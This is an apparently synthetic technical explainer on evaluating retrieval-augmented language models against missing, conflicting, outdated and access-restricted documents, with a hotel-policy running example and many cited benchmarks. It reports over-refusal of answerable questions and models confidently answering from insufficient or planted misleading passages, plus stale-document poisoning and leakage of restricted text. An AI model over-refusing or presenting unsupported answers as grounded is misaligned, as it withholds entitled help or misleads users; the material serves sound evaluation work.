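# Testing retrieval-augmented language models on missing, conflicting, stale and access-restricted documents

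## How retrieval-first question answering works and where it can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search picks passages from a document collection, and a language model then answers a question with those passages as part of its input. Companies use it to build assistants over policies, support tickets and reports that public models were not trained on. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. They saw two advantages over a model alone: people can revise the collection without retraining the model, and they can inspect the text it received.

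Both advantages depend on the state of the collection, or knowledge base, and company collections are untidy. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 realistic documents for an imaginary company, of which 275,000 come from a chat service and only 5,000 from the company wiki. They then deliberately misfiled some documents and added near-duplicates with altered facts, because real collections contain both.

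### From a folder of documents to a cited answer

Suppose a company runs an assistant for travel questions, and an employee asks, "How many hotel nights may I claim?" The current travel policy sets the limit at five per trip.

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts every document into passages short enough to search and to fit into the model's input. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) cut a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters. Cutting can cause errors. If the five-night limit ends up in one passage and its exception for conferences in the next, the search may return only the limit.

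The program then builds an index, a stored form of the passages that it can search quickly. Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the formula corrects for passage length. Embedding search uses a model to convert each passage, and later the question, into a long list of numbers (an embedding). Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. If the travel policy uses the word "accommodation" throughout, a keyword search for "hotel nights" has little to match, but an embedding search can still find the right passage.

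Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. A common rule gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each ranking and adds them up. A passage that comes second in both rankings scores 0.0323, narrowly beating one that comes first in one and fourth in the other, which scores 0.0320. A reranker, a model that reads the question and a candidate passage together, may then reorder the best candidates. This is more exact than comparing two lists of numbers but too slow for a whole collection.

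Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, measured what these steps contribute on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. They counted how often the right document was among the first five results:

| Search method | Right document in the first five |
|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 64.4% |
| Embedding | 58.7% |
| Both, merged | 69.5% |
| Both, merged, then reranked | 81.6% |

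Keyword search beat embeddings here, probably because financial questions are full of exact company names and reporting periods. Even the best setup missed the right document for nearly one question in five. On the Minecraft wiki, a merged search included the right passage in its five results for 91.0% of the answerable questions. For the other 9%, the passage was missing from the model's input, just as it would be if it didn't exist.

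Next the system assembles the prompt, which is the full text that the language model receives. It contains an instruction, the chosen passages, numbered, and the employee's question. The instruction might tell the model to use only those passages and to cite them. The model then writes an answer word by word, such as "You may claim up to five hotel nights per trip", and cites passage 2.

That reference is generated text like the rest of the sentence, and the basic design does not check it. Some systems add a check, such as the assistant for Korean policy reports described in *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026). One call to a model writes the answer from up to twelve numbered passages, and another compares each claim with the source text. A failed check leaves the answer unchanged in one configuration but can replace it with a refusal in others.

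### Answers that come from the model's training

A language model can also answer without retrieved passages. Training stores a great deal of factual information in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge. In the Minecraft experiments, average accuracy on answerable questions was 24.3% without documents and 68.5% with five retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as a strength because a program that can only copy answers from passages would have scored zero.

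Parametric knowledge is a hazard for the travel assistant. Travel rules are common on the web, so the model can easily produce "You may claim up to seven nights per trip" whether or not any passage supports it. If the number happens to be right, a test that checks only the final answer would wrongly attribute it to the documents. A test therefore needs an answer-source rule, which states whether the system may use only the documents or its parametric knowledge as well.

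Telling a model to keep to the documents may not stop it from answering when they lack the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed twelve models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. Given insufficient passages, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions. An embedding search always returns its closest passages, however poor the match, so receiving passages does not show a model that they contain the answer. All twelve were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better, though Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how often it correctly abstained.

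### Missing, conflicting, stale and restricted documents

Documents are missing when nothing in the knowledge base settles the question. For example, the travel policy might cover flights and meals but not hotels. The search still returns the closest text it can find, perhaps the meal allowance per night away, and the error occurs when the model writes its answer and presents that allowance as the limit for hotel nights.

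Documents conflict when they give answers that cannot all be true, as when the finance handbook sets the limit at five nights and the staff intranet sets it at seven. A useful criterion, from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. Limits of five nights for the London office and seven for Singapore are compatible, and a question that doesn't name the office is incomplete. When the sources do conflict, the model may give one figure and leave out the other. If the search puts only one of the two passages in the prompt, neither the model nor the employee has any sign of a disagreement.

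A stale document is genuine and was once valid, but no longer applies when the question is asked. The 2023 travel policy, still in an archive folder, allowed eight nights. Its wording is almost identical to that of the current policy, so the two get similar search scores, and neither keyword overlap nor similarity of meaning reflects which one is in force. The search can therefore return the old policy, and the model can then base its answer on it. This can leave the user worse off than no search at all. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) showed in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a single outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right.

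Restricted documents are those that the person asking is not allowed to read. For example, an engineer might ask about hotels when the company has a travel annex, with a limit of ten nights, that only directors may read. Companies record who may read what in access-control lists, which the search has to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several databases for embeddings had no authentication. A common design fetches the best passages first and checks permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protective measures for RAG, cites a finding by Namboothiri that this design still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries.

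A system can also filter documents correctly by access rights and still give a misleading answer. In *Partial Evidence Bench*, Tallam (2026) studies answers drawn only from the authorised view, the part of the knowledge base that the person asking may read. A secretary who books a director's trip but can't read the annex would get "five nights", with no hint that another document changes the answer.

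The conditions overlap. If the search returns both the 2023 policy and the current one, the stale document is also a conflicting one. Cattan and colleagues treat outdated information as one type of conflict.

### What the assistant can reply

When the passages settle the question, the assistant should simply answer. Otherwise it has several alternatives.

A partial answer gives what the documents support and states what is missing: "The limit is five nights within Europe; I found no rule for other regions." Tallam scores the statement of what is missing separately, by how well it identifies the missing material and the claims that depend on it. In some of Tallam's tasks, company policy forbids any answer, even a partial one, while evidence is missing.

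When sources disagree, the assistant can report the disagreement and cite both sides. Cattan and colleagues want this kind of neutral summary when sources hold different opinions or research findings conflict. When sources disagree only because one is out of date, they want the assistant to give the current answer and allow it to mention the older figure.

A system abstains when it says it lacks the information it needs and gives no answer. Abstention is easily confused with premise denial, which claims that something named in the question is false or does not exist. For example, "The company does not reimburse hotels" is a premise denial, and a policy that never mentions hotels does not support it. Khoeurn and colleagues also distinguish abstention from hedging, in which the system admits that evidence is missing but then supplies speculation or loosely related facts.

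A clarifying question, such as "Which office do you work in?", asks the user for the detail that decides between possible answers. It is worth asking only if the reply would change the answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes this condition in one of its instructions for models, which is to answer a question directly, even if it has several readings, unless the model can reliably give a different answer for another reading.

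Escalation passes the case to a person, along with the information that person needs. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support assistant with four levels. Templates cover routine requests, a single round of search and answer handles most others, a larger model handles the hard cases, and the last level is a person.

A basic system rarely asks a question or abstains instead of answering. *PassiveQA* (2026) tested whether a seven-billion-parameter model could choose correctly between answering, asking and abstaining, using a test set with equal numbers of each case. The model chose correctly in 81% of the cases that called for an answer, 12% of those that called for a question and 9% of those that called for abstention.

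### Why accuracy on answerable questions is not enough

A developer who tested that system only on questions with an answer would see the 81% and nothing else. Chen and colleagues gave each of their models 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, which is enough to fill in the whole picture. Here are the results for Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, and SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model:

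| | System answers | System declines |
|---|---|---|
| Passages hold the answer | Useful, if correct (Phi-4 81.7%, SmolLM2 99.7%) | Over-refusal (Phi-4 18.3%, SmolLM2 0.3%) |
| Passages lack the answer | Unsupported answer (Phi-4 40.0%, SmolLM2 99.3%) | Correct abstention (Phi-4 60.0%, SmolLM2 0.7%) |

Accuracy on answerable questions is calculated only from the top row, where SmolLM2 appears never to decline a question it could answer. The bottom row shows why: it answers almost every question, whatever the passages contain. The opposite error also matters, because a program that declined every question would have a perfect bottom row but be useless. In the Korean policy test, a basic RAG system declined the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones.

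Across 40 model configurations, Thakur and colleagues found no statistically significant association between accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones (rank correlation −0.28, p = 0.08). Averaging scores across all questions can also hide failures to abstain. Only 20 of the 500 questions in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* ask for information that the collection lacks, so a system that invented answers to all 20 would lose four percentage points.

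Researchers were testing programs on questions that the text cannot answer before RAG existed. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a program read a paragraph that always contained the answer, so it could pick the most likely-looking phrase without checking whether the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph cannot answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and shortly after mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the tempting wrong answer. The strongest type of program tested scored 85.8 on the old dataset and 66.3 on the new one, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. On the new dataset, humans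 scored 89.5, and always abstaining would have scored 48.9.

SQuAD 2.0 supplies the paragraph with each question, so it involves no search. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the idea to retrieved text with a test set called RGB. In its "negative rejection" test, each model received a question about recent news and five related documents, none of which contained the answer. The instructions were to reply in that case with a fixed sentence about insufficient information. ChatGPT did best, declining to answer 45% of the English questions and 43.33% of the Chinese ones. Those figures count every reply in which a language model, used as an automatic judge, found any sign of refusal. ChatGPT produced the fixed sentence itself for only 24.67% of the English questions and 5.33% of the Chinese ones. Another model, when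 asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, named Germany and gave medal counts from the 2018 Games.

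## What a test case must specify

A test case must specify the user's role, the date and the contents of the knowledge base, as well as the question and the expected answer, because the right answer can depend on all three. At the company with the travel assistant, the right answer to "How many hotel nights may I claim?" is five for most employees today, but it was eight in 2023 and is ten for a director. If nobody ever added a hotel rule to the knowledge base, the assistant should say that its search found none.

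At least one published test set has the same problem. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) contains 240 tasks based on 80 invented company policies, and one question has identical wording but different answers in the returns tasks and the legal tasks. The search ranked the right document first for only one of the two. When Shams specified which department each question belonged to, the search ranked the right document first for both.

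### The parts of a test case

A complete test case specifies the question, who is asking and what they may read, the date of asking, a fixed copy (snapshot) of the knowledge base, the rule for where the answer may come from, and the expected response and any acceptable alternatives.

The table below starts from one complete case and changes one part at a time. In the starting case, the knowledge base holds the current travel policy (five nights, valid until 31 December 2026), the archived 2023 policy (eight nights) and the directors' annex (ten nights). The right response is "five nights per trip".

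| Part | Starting case | Change | Right response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "How many hotel nights may I claim?" | "How many could I claim in 2023?" | Eight nights |
| Person asking | An engineer | A director, who may read the annex | Ten nights |
| Date of asking | 1 December 2026 | 4 January 2027 | The five-night limit has expired, and no later rule turned up |
| Knowledge base | All three documents | No document with a hotel limit | Abstention |
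| Answer-source rule | Documents only | Documents or parametric knowledge | Still five nights, because a document settles it |

One question can become several test cases, depending on who asks it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) takes existing questions about databases and labels each one for four roles, from broad access to very little. The model should refuse a question about students' email addresses if the person asking may read the table of students but not its email column. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) likewise keeps a request identical and changes one fact in the company's records that determines whether the person may make it.

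A test case must state the date on which its question is asked. This is easy to forget because the date is obvious on the day someone writes the test. If a colleague reruns the hotel question in 2027 without a stated date, nobody can tell whether "five nights" should still pass. *TimelyRAG* (2026) has a test set of 12,000 questions about changing rules, and it stores the time of asking with each question, along with the documents needed to answer it at that time.

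The snapshot keeps the documents from changing between runs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live web search with a fixed, human-checked collection because live search makes it hard to tell how much the retriever contributed to a result. Khoeurn and colleagues built the indexes for their Korean reports once and froze them before running any questions.

Without a snapshot, answers can change simply because the collection has grown. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) put 400 questions to a system twice with a small web collection and twice with a larger one that included the smaller. Answers differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons between the two collections and 10.9% of comparisons within the same collection, so the added documents account for about ten percentage points. A tester who ran each collection only once would have attributed about twice that to them. Accuracy fell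 by only 1.5 points, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

A test case may need to specify dates and other metadata as well as text, because models often see them next to each passage. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, for example one with an athlete's old team and one with the new team, and asked about a day on which the newer version was current. Each version carried the date of its last edit and the date on which a program had collected it. Swapping the two collection dates, which were one day apart, gave the older version the date named in the question and lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on Wikipedia pages, so stronger models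 may be less easily misled.

A tester needs to record three dates: when an employee asks about a policy, when the policy's text last changed, and when the system copied it. If a program recopies an archive folder containing a 2023 policy, the policy's copy date changes even though its text has not.

A test case must also specify more than a reference answer for the expected response. For each question, Sun and colleagues store the answer, the individual facts it must contain and, where they exist, the documents that hold those facts. For some questions, they also store false statements that a system might make if it used a similar but wrong document. In the hotel case, one such statement would be "the current limit is eight nights".

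If the right response may be something other than an answer, the test case must specify what kind of response it calls for. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants, grades permission cases in two steps. An automatic judge first labels whether the assistant disclosed the protected fact correctly, disclosed it wrongly, said it didn't know, refused, or did something else. A fixed table then converts that label into a grade based on the expected action for the case. The judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether a refusal should pass, which depends on the case.

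Shams's main score omits this step. It accepts only the reference answer with valid citations, so every response in the cases with denied permissions counts as a failure, even a proper refusal. In a small follow-up with one model, Shams compared a plain system with one that could abstain or reject bad evidence. By the main score, the plain system had 25 successes out of 72 and the other had 24. When a proper non-answer counted as right in the cases that called for one, the plain system had 36 and the other had 72.

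### The answer-source rule

A test case must specify whether the system may answer from parametric knowledge or only from the company's documents. Suppose an employee asks which currency to bring to Singapore, and no company document mentions it. A language model can easily answer "Singapore dollars" from parametric knowledge. If the test restricts the system to the documents, that answer fails and abstaining passes. If the test also allows parametric knowledge, the answer passes and abstaining counts as over-refusal.

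Researchers have made opposite choices about whether a model may answer from memory. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tells models to answer only from the passages. In one condition, an edited passage supports a wrong answer and no passage supports the right one, so a model that gives any answer fails, even if the answer is correct. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, allow models to use both the passages and memory. When a model knows the answer and the passages are unhelpful, they train it to give the correct answer and treat "I don't know" as a mistake. A model that ignored a misleading passage and answered correctly from memory would therefore fail Setiawan's test while doing what Shin and colleagues want.

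Allowing the model to use parametric knowledge changes the target response only when the model can answer a question and the documents can't. If it is allowed, the answer key depends on the model. Shin and colleagues sample several answers without documents and count a question as known if a large enough share is correct. Another model may answer different questions correctly, so the right response to one question can differ between two systems. If neither the model nor the documents can supply the answer, the target response is "I don't know". Even the correct answer then counts as one to avoid, because it would be a lucky guess. A documents-only rule lets a tester use one answer key for every model.

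The rule also changes how to read a refusal rate. Thakur and colleagues gave nine model configurations only the top-ranked passage for each question and tested them with two instructions, the documents-only one from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) and their own, which permits parametric knowledge. The models declined between 33% and 78% of the answerable questions under the documents-only instruction, and between 5% and 19% when parametric knowledge was allowed. Many of the documents-only refusals were correct under that rule rather than over-refusals, because the passage supplied was the one behind the question in only 46% of cases. The rule may not explain the whole gap, because the *RefusalBench* instruction also lists refusal codes, which could encourage refusals.

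Running the question without any documents helps to show where a correct answer came from. If the model is right without them, a correct answer with them is little evidence that the search worked. However, models can also guess correctly. Thakur and colleagues put their 300 unanswerable questions to models without retrieval, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8%, although its training data ended before anyone had written the wiki pages with the answers. They attribute the score to good guesses based on older game rules. A documents-only test is therefore safer with invented facts that are hard to guess, such as a hotel limit of eleven rather than five.

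### Five versions of one question

Once these parts are fixed, a tester can write matched versions of the hotel question that differ only in one feature of the knowledge base or its permissions. In all five versions below, an engineer asks the question on 1 December 2026, and the system may use only the documents to answer. In the first version, the current travel policy is the only document that gives a hotel limit.

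| Version | Knowledge base | Expected response | Responses that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present | Current policy: five nights | "Five nights per trip", citing the policy | Abstention, or any other number |
| Answer removed | Current policy without its hotel paragraph | Says it found no hotel limit; may name someone to ask | Any number, or "the company does not pay for hotels" |
| Contradiction | Current policy, plus an equally recent and official intranet page: seven nights | Gives both limits and their sources; may suggest asking the travel desk | Five alone or seven alone |
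| Superseded policy | Current policy, plus the 2023 policy: eight nights | Five nights; may add that the limit used to be eight | Eight as the current limit |
| Restricted policy | Current policy, which only managers may read | Says it found no hotel limit in the documents open to the engineer; may name someone to ask | Any number, including the correct five |

Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to documents that contradict each other, so the test case must record which response the tester expects. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, expect the model to refuse and give the contradiction as its reason.

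Matched versions make the cause of a failure much easier to find. If the assistant passes the first version and repeatedly fails the fourth, the old policy is responsible, because nothing else changed. With two unrelated questions, the second could have been harder. Each version still needs several runs, since Ning's repeats show how often answers differ between identical runs.

Setiawan used this design on questions from two public datasets and always supplied five passages, so input length can't explain the differences in the results. Three small models, told to abstain when the passages were insufficient, answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and dataset. A test that covered only missing answers would have made these models look very cautious.

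The model must be able to handle the starting version, so that a failure on the altered version is unlikely to come from the difficulty of the original question. Muhamed and colleagues built one of their test sets from 100 questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly, then introduced defects such as a missing fact or a contradiction. Ahmed and colleagues also started from correct answers. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of their medical questions correctly without documents, and adding one outdated document overturned 74 of those answers.

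Some questions cannot be altered cleanly. Setiawan could make a clean substitution for only 532 of 1,000 questions. A comparison between versions of the test should leave the other 468 out of every version, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. Alterations can also fail to do what the tester intended. Muhamed and colleagues kept an altered case only if every checking model approved it, yet a human expert still rejected 6.9% of the sampled single-document cases and 11.7% of the sampled multi-document cases. A person therefore needs to read the altered cases before attributing failures to the model.

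If the access filter works, the model receives no hotel limit in either the second or the fifth version, so it cannot distinguish a rule that doesn't exist from one the engineer isn't allowed to read. The tester should expect the same kind of response to both, unless the system adds a notice that it has withheld something. The company must decide whether to allow that notice, because it reveals that a restricted document exists.

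### Cases that combine two conditions

An assistant can pass all five versions and still fail when two conditions occur together. Suppose only managers may read the current policy, while the 2023 policy remains open to everyone. When the engineer asks, the filter correctly removes the current policy and the search returns the 2023 policy. The assistant replies "eight nights" and cites a genuine company document. The superseded-policy version doesn't test for this because the assistant has both policies and can choose the later one, and the restricted-policy version doesn't because it contains no old policy.

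A good response would be: "The only travel policy you can access dates from 2023 and allowed eight nights. I can't confirm that it still applies." A response that abstains and names the travel desk should also pass. "Eight nights" without a warning fails, and so does "five nights", which would disclose the restricted policy. The case is fair only if the snapshot contains some reason to doubt the old policy, such as an end date or a status field. If the 2023 policy has no date, the company needs to fix its records before testing the model again.

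Now suppose everyone can read the current policy, which sets a limit of five nights, but only the finance team can read the intranet page that sets seven. An accountant should receive both limits. The engineer can see only the policy, so "five nights" looks like a complete answer. The contradiction version does not expose this problem because it lets the engineer read both documents.

When a test case includes access-restricted documents, Tallam stores the full document set, the subset the user may read, a reference answer for each, a description of the gap the system should report, and whether a partial answer is allowed. In one case, a user asks whether a business deal should go ahead. The documents the user may read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability, and the answer from the full set is to block the deal. The expected response is to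 withhold a recommendation and report that the liability annex is missing.

A system can reasonably meet that requirement because another document the user can see states that it excludes restricted material. The engineer's documents contain no such statement, so the model's input could be identical to the input in the first version, where a plain "five nights" is right. The model would then have no basis for adding a caveat. The tester can either put a visible notice in the knowledge base or test whether the access filter, which can record what it removed, passes a warning to the model.

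### Finding the stage that failed

A wrong answer alone does not show whether the search or the model was at fault. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines a retrieval failure as a search that returns no passage from the right source. In a generation failure, the passages contain the answer but the model still gets it wrong. The distinction matters because developers fix retrieval failures by changing the search or the index, and generation failures by changing the prompt or the model. A change that helps retrieval can also hurt generation. Retrieving more passages raised the chance of including the right one, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined.

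To separate the retrieval and generation stages, a tester runs each case once with the live retriever and once with hand-picked passages, keeping the question, instruction and model the same. The hand-picked passages should provide sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer, unless the question is meant to be unanswerable, in which case they should be related to it but not contain the answer. All hand-picked passages must come from documents the test user is authorised to see, or the second run would expose restricted text.

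| | Right with hand-picked passages | Wrong with hand-picked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right with live retriever | Both stages probably work | Check the passages and the answer's source |
| Wrong with live retriever | The search is the likely cause | The model or instruction fails; the search may also fail |

If the assistant is wrong only with the live retriever, the search may have missed the current policy, returned only the 2023 one or let through a restricted document. It may also have returned the right passage along with distracting ones, though the harm from this can be small. When models answered a question in Setiawan's test, they were exactly correct 56.9% of the time with five supporting passages and 54.9% of the time with three supporting and two unhelpful ones.

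If the assistant is wrong both times, better search alone won't fix the case. The search may still be faulty, so the tester also has to look at what it returned.

A model can unexpectedly answer correctly with the live retriever but incorrectly with hand-picked passages. The tester may have chosen badly, the search may have found a better passage, or the answers may vary between runs. The model may also have answered from parametric knowledge in the live run, which fails under a documents-only rule. This may also have happened when both answers are right, so it is worth checking that the live passages contained the answer.

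Two runs also make the grading of abstentions fairer. If the model may answer only from the documents and no retrieved passage settles the question, abstaining is the correct response to its input, even though the system as a whole has failed to answer an answerable question.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a method that needs only one run. For each wrong answer, a program checks whether the search returned at least 70% of the required evidence, then whether that evidence reached the final prompt. It attributes the error to the model only if both checks pass. The threshold is below 100% because systems can often answer correctly from partial evidence. The program assigns one main cause to each error, so the second run is still needed to show whether the model would also have failed with the right passages.

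Testers can find some search faults without calling a language model. Shams measured how often the search ranked the required document first. It did so for 48.3% of tasks, and for 89.6% when the search included a step that prefers documents whose status and year show they are in force.

Finding the stage where a failure occurs matters because a repair usually helps with only one kind of fault. In Shams's tests of nine models, some cases failed because a search tool returned its results in a changed format. A program that restored the expected format raised success in those cases from 0% to 91.3%, but success stayed at 0% in the cases where the index held only outdated policies.

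## Questions whose answer is not in the documents

To test an assistant on questions whose answers are not in its documents, a tester needs a way to decide which passages contain an answer. Passages on the right topic often don't contain one. For example, a page about hotel bookings may cover prices and approvals but not how many nights an employee may claim.

### When passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its passages as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. The answer must be of the right kind (a question about a birthplace needs a place), and the passages must contain everything needed to give it definitely. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

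Some questions take several steps to answer. The reader may combine facts from the passages but may not add a link that the passages lack. For example, a passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother is not enough to determine where Bob comes from. The passages are sufficient if they also identify Alice as Bob's mother and give New York as the birthplace of all her children.

Sufficiency is harder to judge when the passages or the question are ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. When the question itself is ambiguous, the passages must distinguish its possible meanings and answer each one. For "What sport does Mia play?", Joren and colleagues accept passages about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia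 from California who plays volleyball, since they provide an answer whichever Mia the user means. By the same reasoning, limits of five nights for London and seven for Singapore are sufficient for the hotel question, even though the assistant may not know the employee's office. The test case must therefore still specify whether asking a clarifying question counts as a pass.

Passages can be sufficient and still contain a wrong answer. If the search returns only the 2023 travel policy, the context is sufficient because "eight nights" is plausible given the text, even though the limit is now five. Joren and colleagues allow this for two reasons. A system in use has no answer key, so it could not apply a test that required the true answer. Reference answers in public datasets are also sometimes wrong, for instance when two people share a name, and those errors should not affect the label. The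 drawback is that the label shows only whether the model had grounds for an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

Because the label depends only on the question and the passages, a language model can assign it. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases by hand and compared several automatic methods against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the hand labels in 93.0% of cases when given instructions and one worked example, and in 87.0% without the example. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text gave the right label in 80.9% of cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is about 87% to 96%.

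The labels also suggest that some questions in existing datasets are wrongly counted as answerable. MuSiQue is a set of multi-step questions, each with 20 passages, and its standard subset is meant to contain only answerable questions. The labelling model labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of a sample. Even allowing for labelling errors, a tester who treated every abstention on these questions as over-refusal would penalise many correct responses.

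### What models do with insufficient passages

Leading models in 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, or fill a gap in the passages from parametric knowledge (facts remembered from training). Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of these correct answers. The answers count as failures if the system may use only the documents, but if it may also use parametric knowledge, declining whenever the label is "insufficient" would lose them.

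Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) turns the two into one score, and the system abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate. Among the answers given, the method increased the share that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, however, adding the label worked no better than using the model's confidence alone.

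The same experiments suggested that retrieval makes models less willing to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Retrieval can make newer models abstain more. In *MuninAI* (2026), a test of an assistant for research groups, Qwen3.8 abstained on 4.0% of questions without documents and 49.8% with five retrieved abstracts, and Qwen3.6 went from 22.6% to 74.9%. When the search missed the relevant document, these models treated the abstracts as authoritative and concluded that the information was unavailable. Abstaining is correct if a model must answer only from the documents, but here the models abstained on questions they could otherwise have answered, and both scored worse with retrieval than without it.

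Retrieval has no consistent effect on how often models abstain, and newer models still make both kinds of error. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models wrote plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, also declined to answer 12.0% of the questions for which it had enough information. The experiments below on removed documents and partly covered questions show that the instruction given to a model matters at least as much as the model's age.

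### When the passages support a wrong answer

Telling a model to abstain when the passages are insufficient gives only limited protection against passages that answer the question incorrectly. Setiawan tested this by replacing the correct answer in a genuine passage with a wrong one of the same type. For example, in a passage for a question about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The other four passages were related to the question but didn't contain an answer.

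Without the instruction, the three small models answered 58.2% of these questions on average. With it, they still answered 41.6%, although they almost always abstained when the answer was simply missing. Of the answers they gave despite the instruction, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Setiawan tried three ways to make the models more careful. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning about whether the passages were sufficient. The other two had the model answer again from memory, without the passages, and could abstain only if the model was confident in that second answer. One abstained when the two answers disagreed, and the other when a separate model found that a passage contradicted the answer from memory.

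| Method | Questions answered despite a misleading passage | Correct answers lost when all passages were good |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | Baseline |
| Reasoning about sufficiency | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Both memory checks prevented many wrong answers but also lost many correct ones. The models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and could answer few of the questions from memory, so a larger model might do better on public facts. Even a very good memory is little help with a company's own rules, because no model has learned from public text that this company's hotel limit is five nights. A memory check therefore has nothing reliable to compare with "eight nights".

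### Making questions that the documents cannot answer

The most direct method is to remove the text that answers a question. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) automated this in *Know Or Not* with a software library called KnowOrNot. A language model breaks the source documents into single facts and writes one question-answer pair for each. Filters then discard pairs that are too similar in wording or meaning, and the remaining pairs become the knowledge base. To test a question, the library leaves out that question's pair and gives the model being tested either all the other pairs or the five most similar to the question. Since no other pair should contain the answer, the model should abstain.

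Foo and colleagues applied this to 331 questions about Singapore government policies on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. GPT-4o was given five retrieved pairs and a basic instruction to cite its sources and say when it found nothing relevant. It abstained on 40.2% of the questions. A stricter instruction to rely only on the supplied text raised this to 60.7%. When the prompt contained all the other pairs, the model abstained on only 49.2% under the strict instruction, perhaps because more related text offers more material for a wrong answer. Of the answers it gave under the strict instruction with five pairs, only 33.1% were at least partly correct.

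Another method is to keep the knowledge base unchanged and write new questions that it cannot answer. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this, UAEval4RAG. The tool extracts key phrases from the knowledge base, collects recent news articles on those topics, and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the knowledge base for each question and keeps only the questions that no retrieved passage answers.

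These "out-of-database" questions are one of six categories in UAEval4RAG. The other five contain requests that are faulty or unsuitable in themselves:

- underspecified requests, such as "Is a pet allowed?" without a location;
- requests with a false presupposition, such as one for the opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia that does not exist;
- nonsensical requests, such as "How do I turn purple into time?";
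- requests for a format the system cannot produce, such as a photo from a text-only assistant;
- requests that raise safety concerns and relate closely to the documents.

For these categories, a language model reads a random passage, writes a request that fits the category and explains why it fits. A second model call checks the result. Three of the researchers reviewed samples of 100 requests and judged that 92% fitted their category.

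Results vary widely between categories, so an average across them is a poor measure of how a model handles missing answers. On questions based on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 52.5% of all unanswerable requests, but to 81% of out-of-database questions and 17% of underspecified ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95% and 30% on the same two categories.

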